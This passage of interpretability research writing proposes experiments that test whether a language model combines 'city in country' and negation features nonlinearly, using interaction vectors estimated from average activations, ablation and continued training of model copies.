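Marks's statements about cities would be a good test of whether a language model uses a nonlinear combination. Let c be 1 if the city is in the named country, and n be 1 if the statement contains "not". The statement is true when exactly one of them is 1, so a model that classifies such statements correctly must combine c and n nonlinearly somewhere. The task doesn't require the model to combine "not" with "Alice".

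For either pair of properties, an experimenter can estimate the interaction from the average activations in the four balanced cases, with $\bar h_{11}$ standing for the average when both properties are present:

$$w_{ab}=\bar h_{11}-\bar h_{10}-\bar h_{01}+\bar h_{00}.$$

The experimenter would then subtract this vector from the activations when both properties are present and ask the model whether the statement is true. If the layer carries the combination that the model uses, removing the interaction between c and n should make the model answer that "The city of Calgary is not in Canada" is true. The model should still represent Calgary's location and the presence of the word "not". Removing the interaction between "Alice" and "not" should have no more effect than removing a random vector of the same length, even though a probe can read their XOR.

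It is harder to show that the feature directions are arranged to support such combinations. Moving a direction would disrupt the model whatever the arrangement is for, because the later weights are adapted to its old position. A fairer test would continue training two copies of the same model on the same inputs, one to output separately whether "Alice" and "not" are present, and the other to output whether exactly one of them is. If the arrangement serves readout, the geometry of these two features should change more in the second copy, and the difference should recur when the training is repeated with other pairs and other random seeds.
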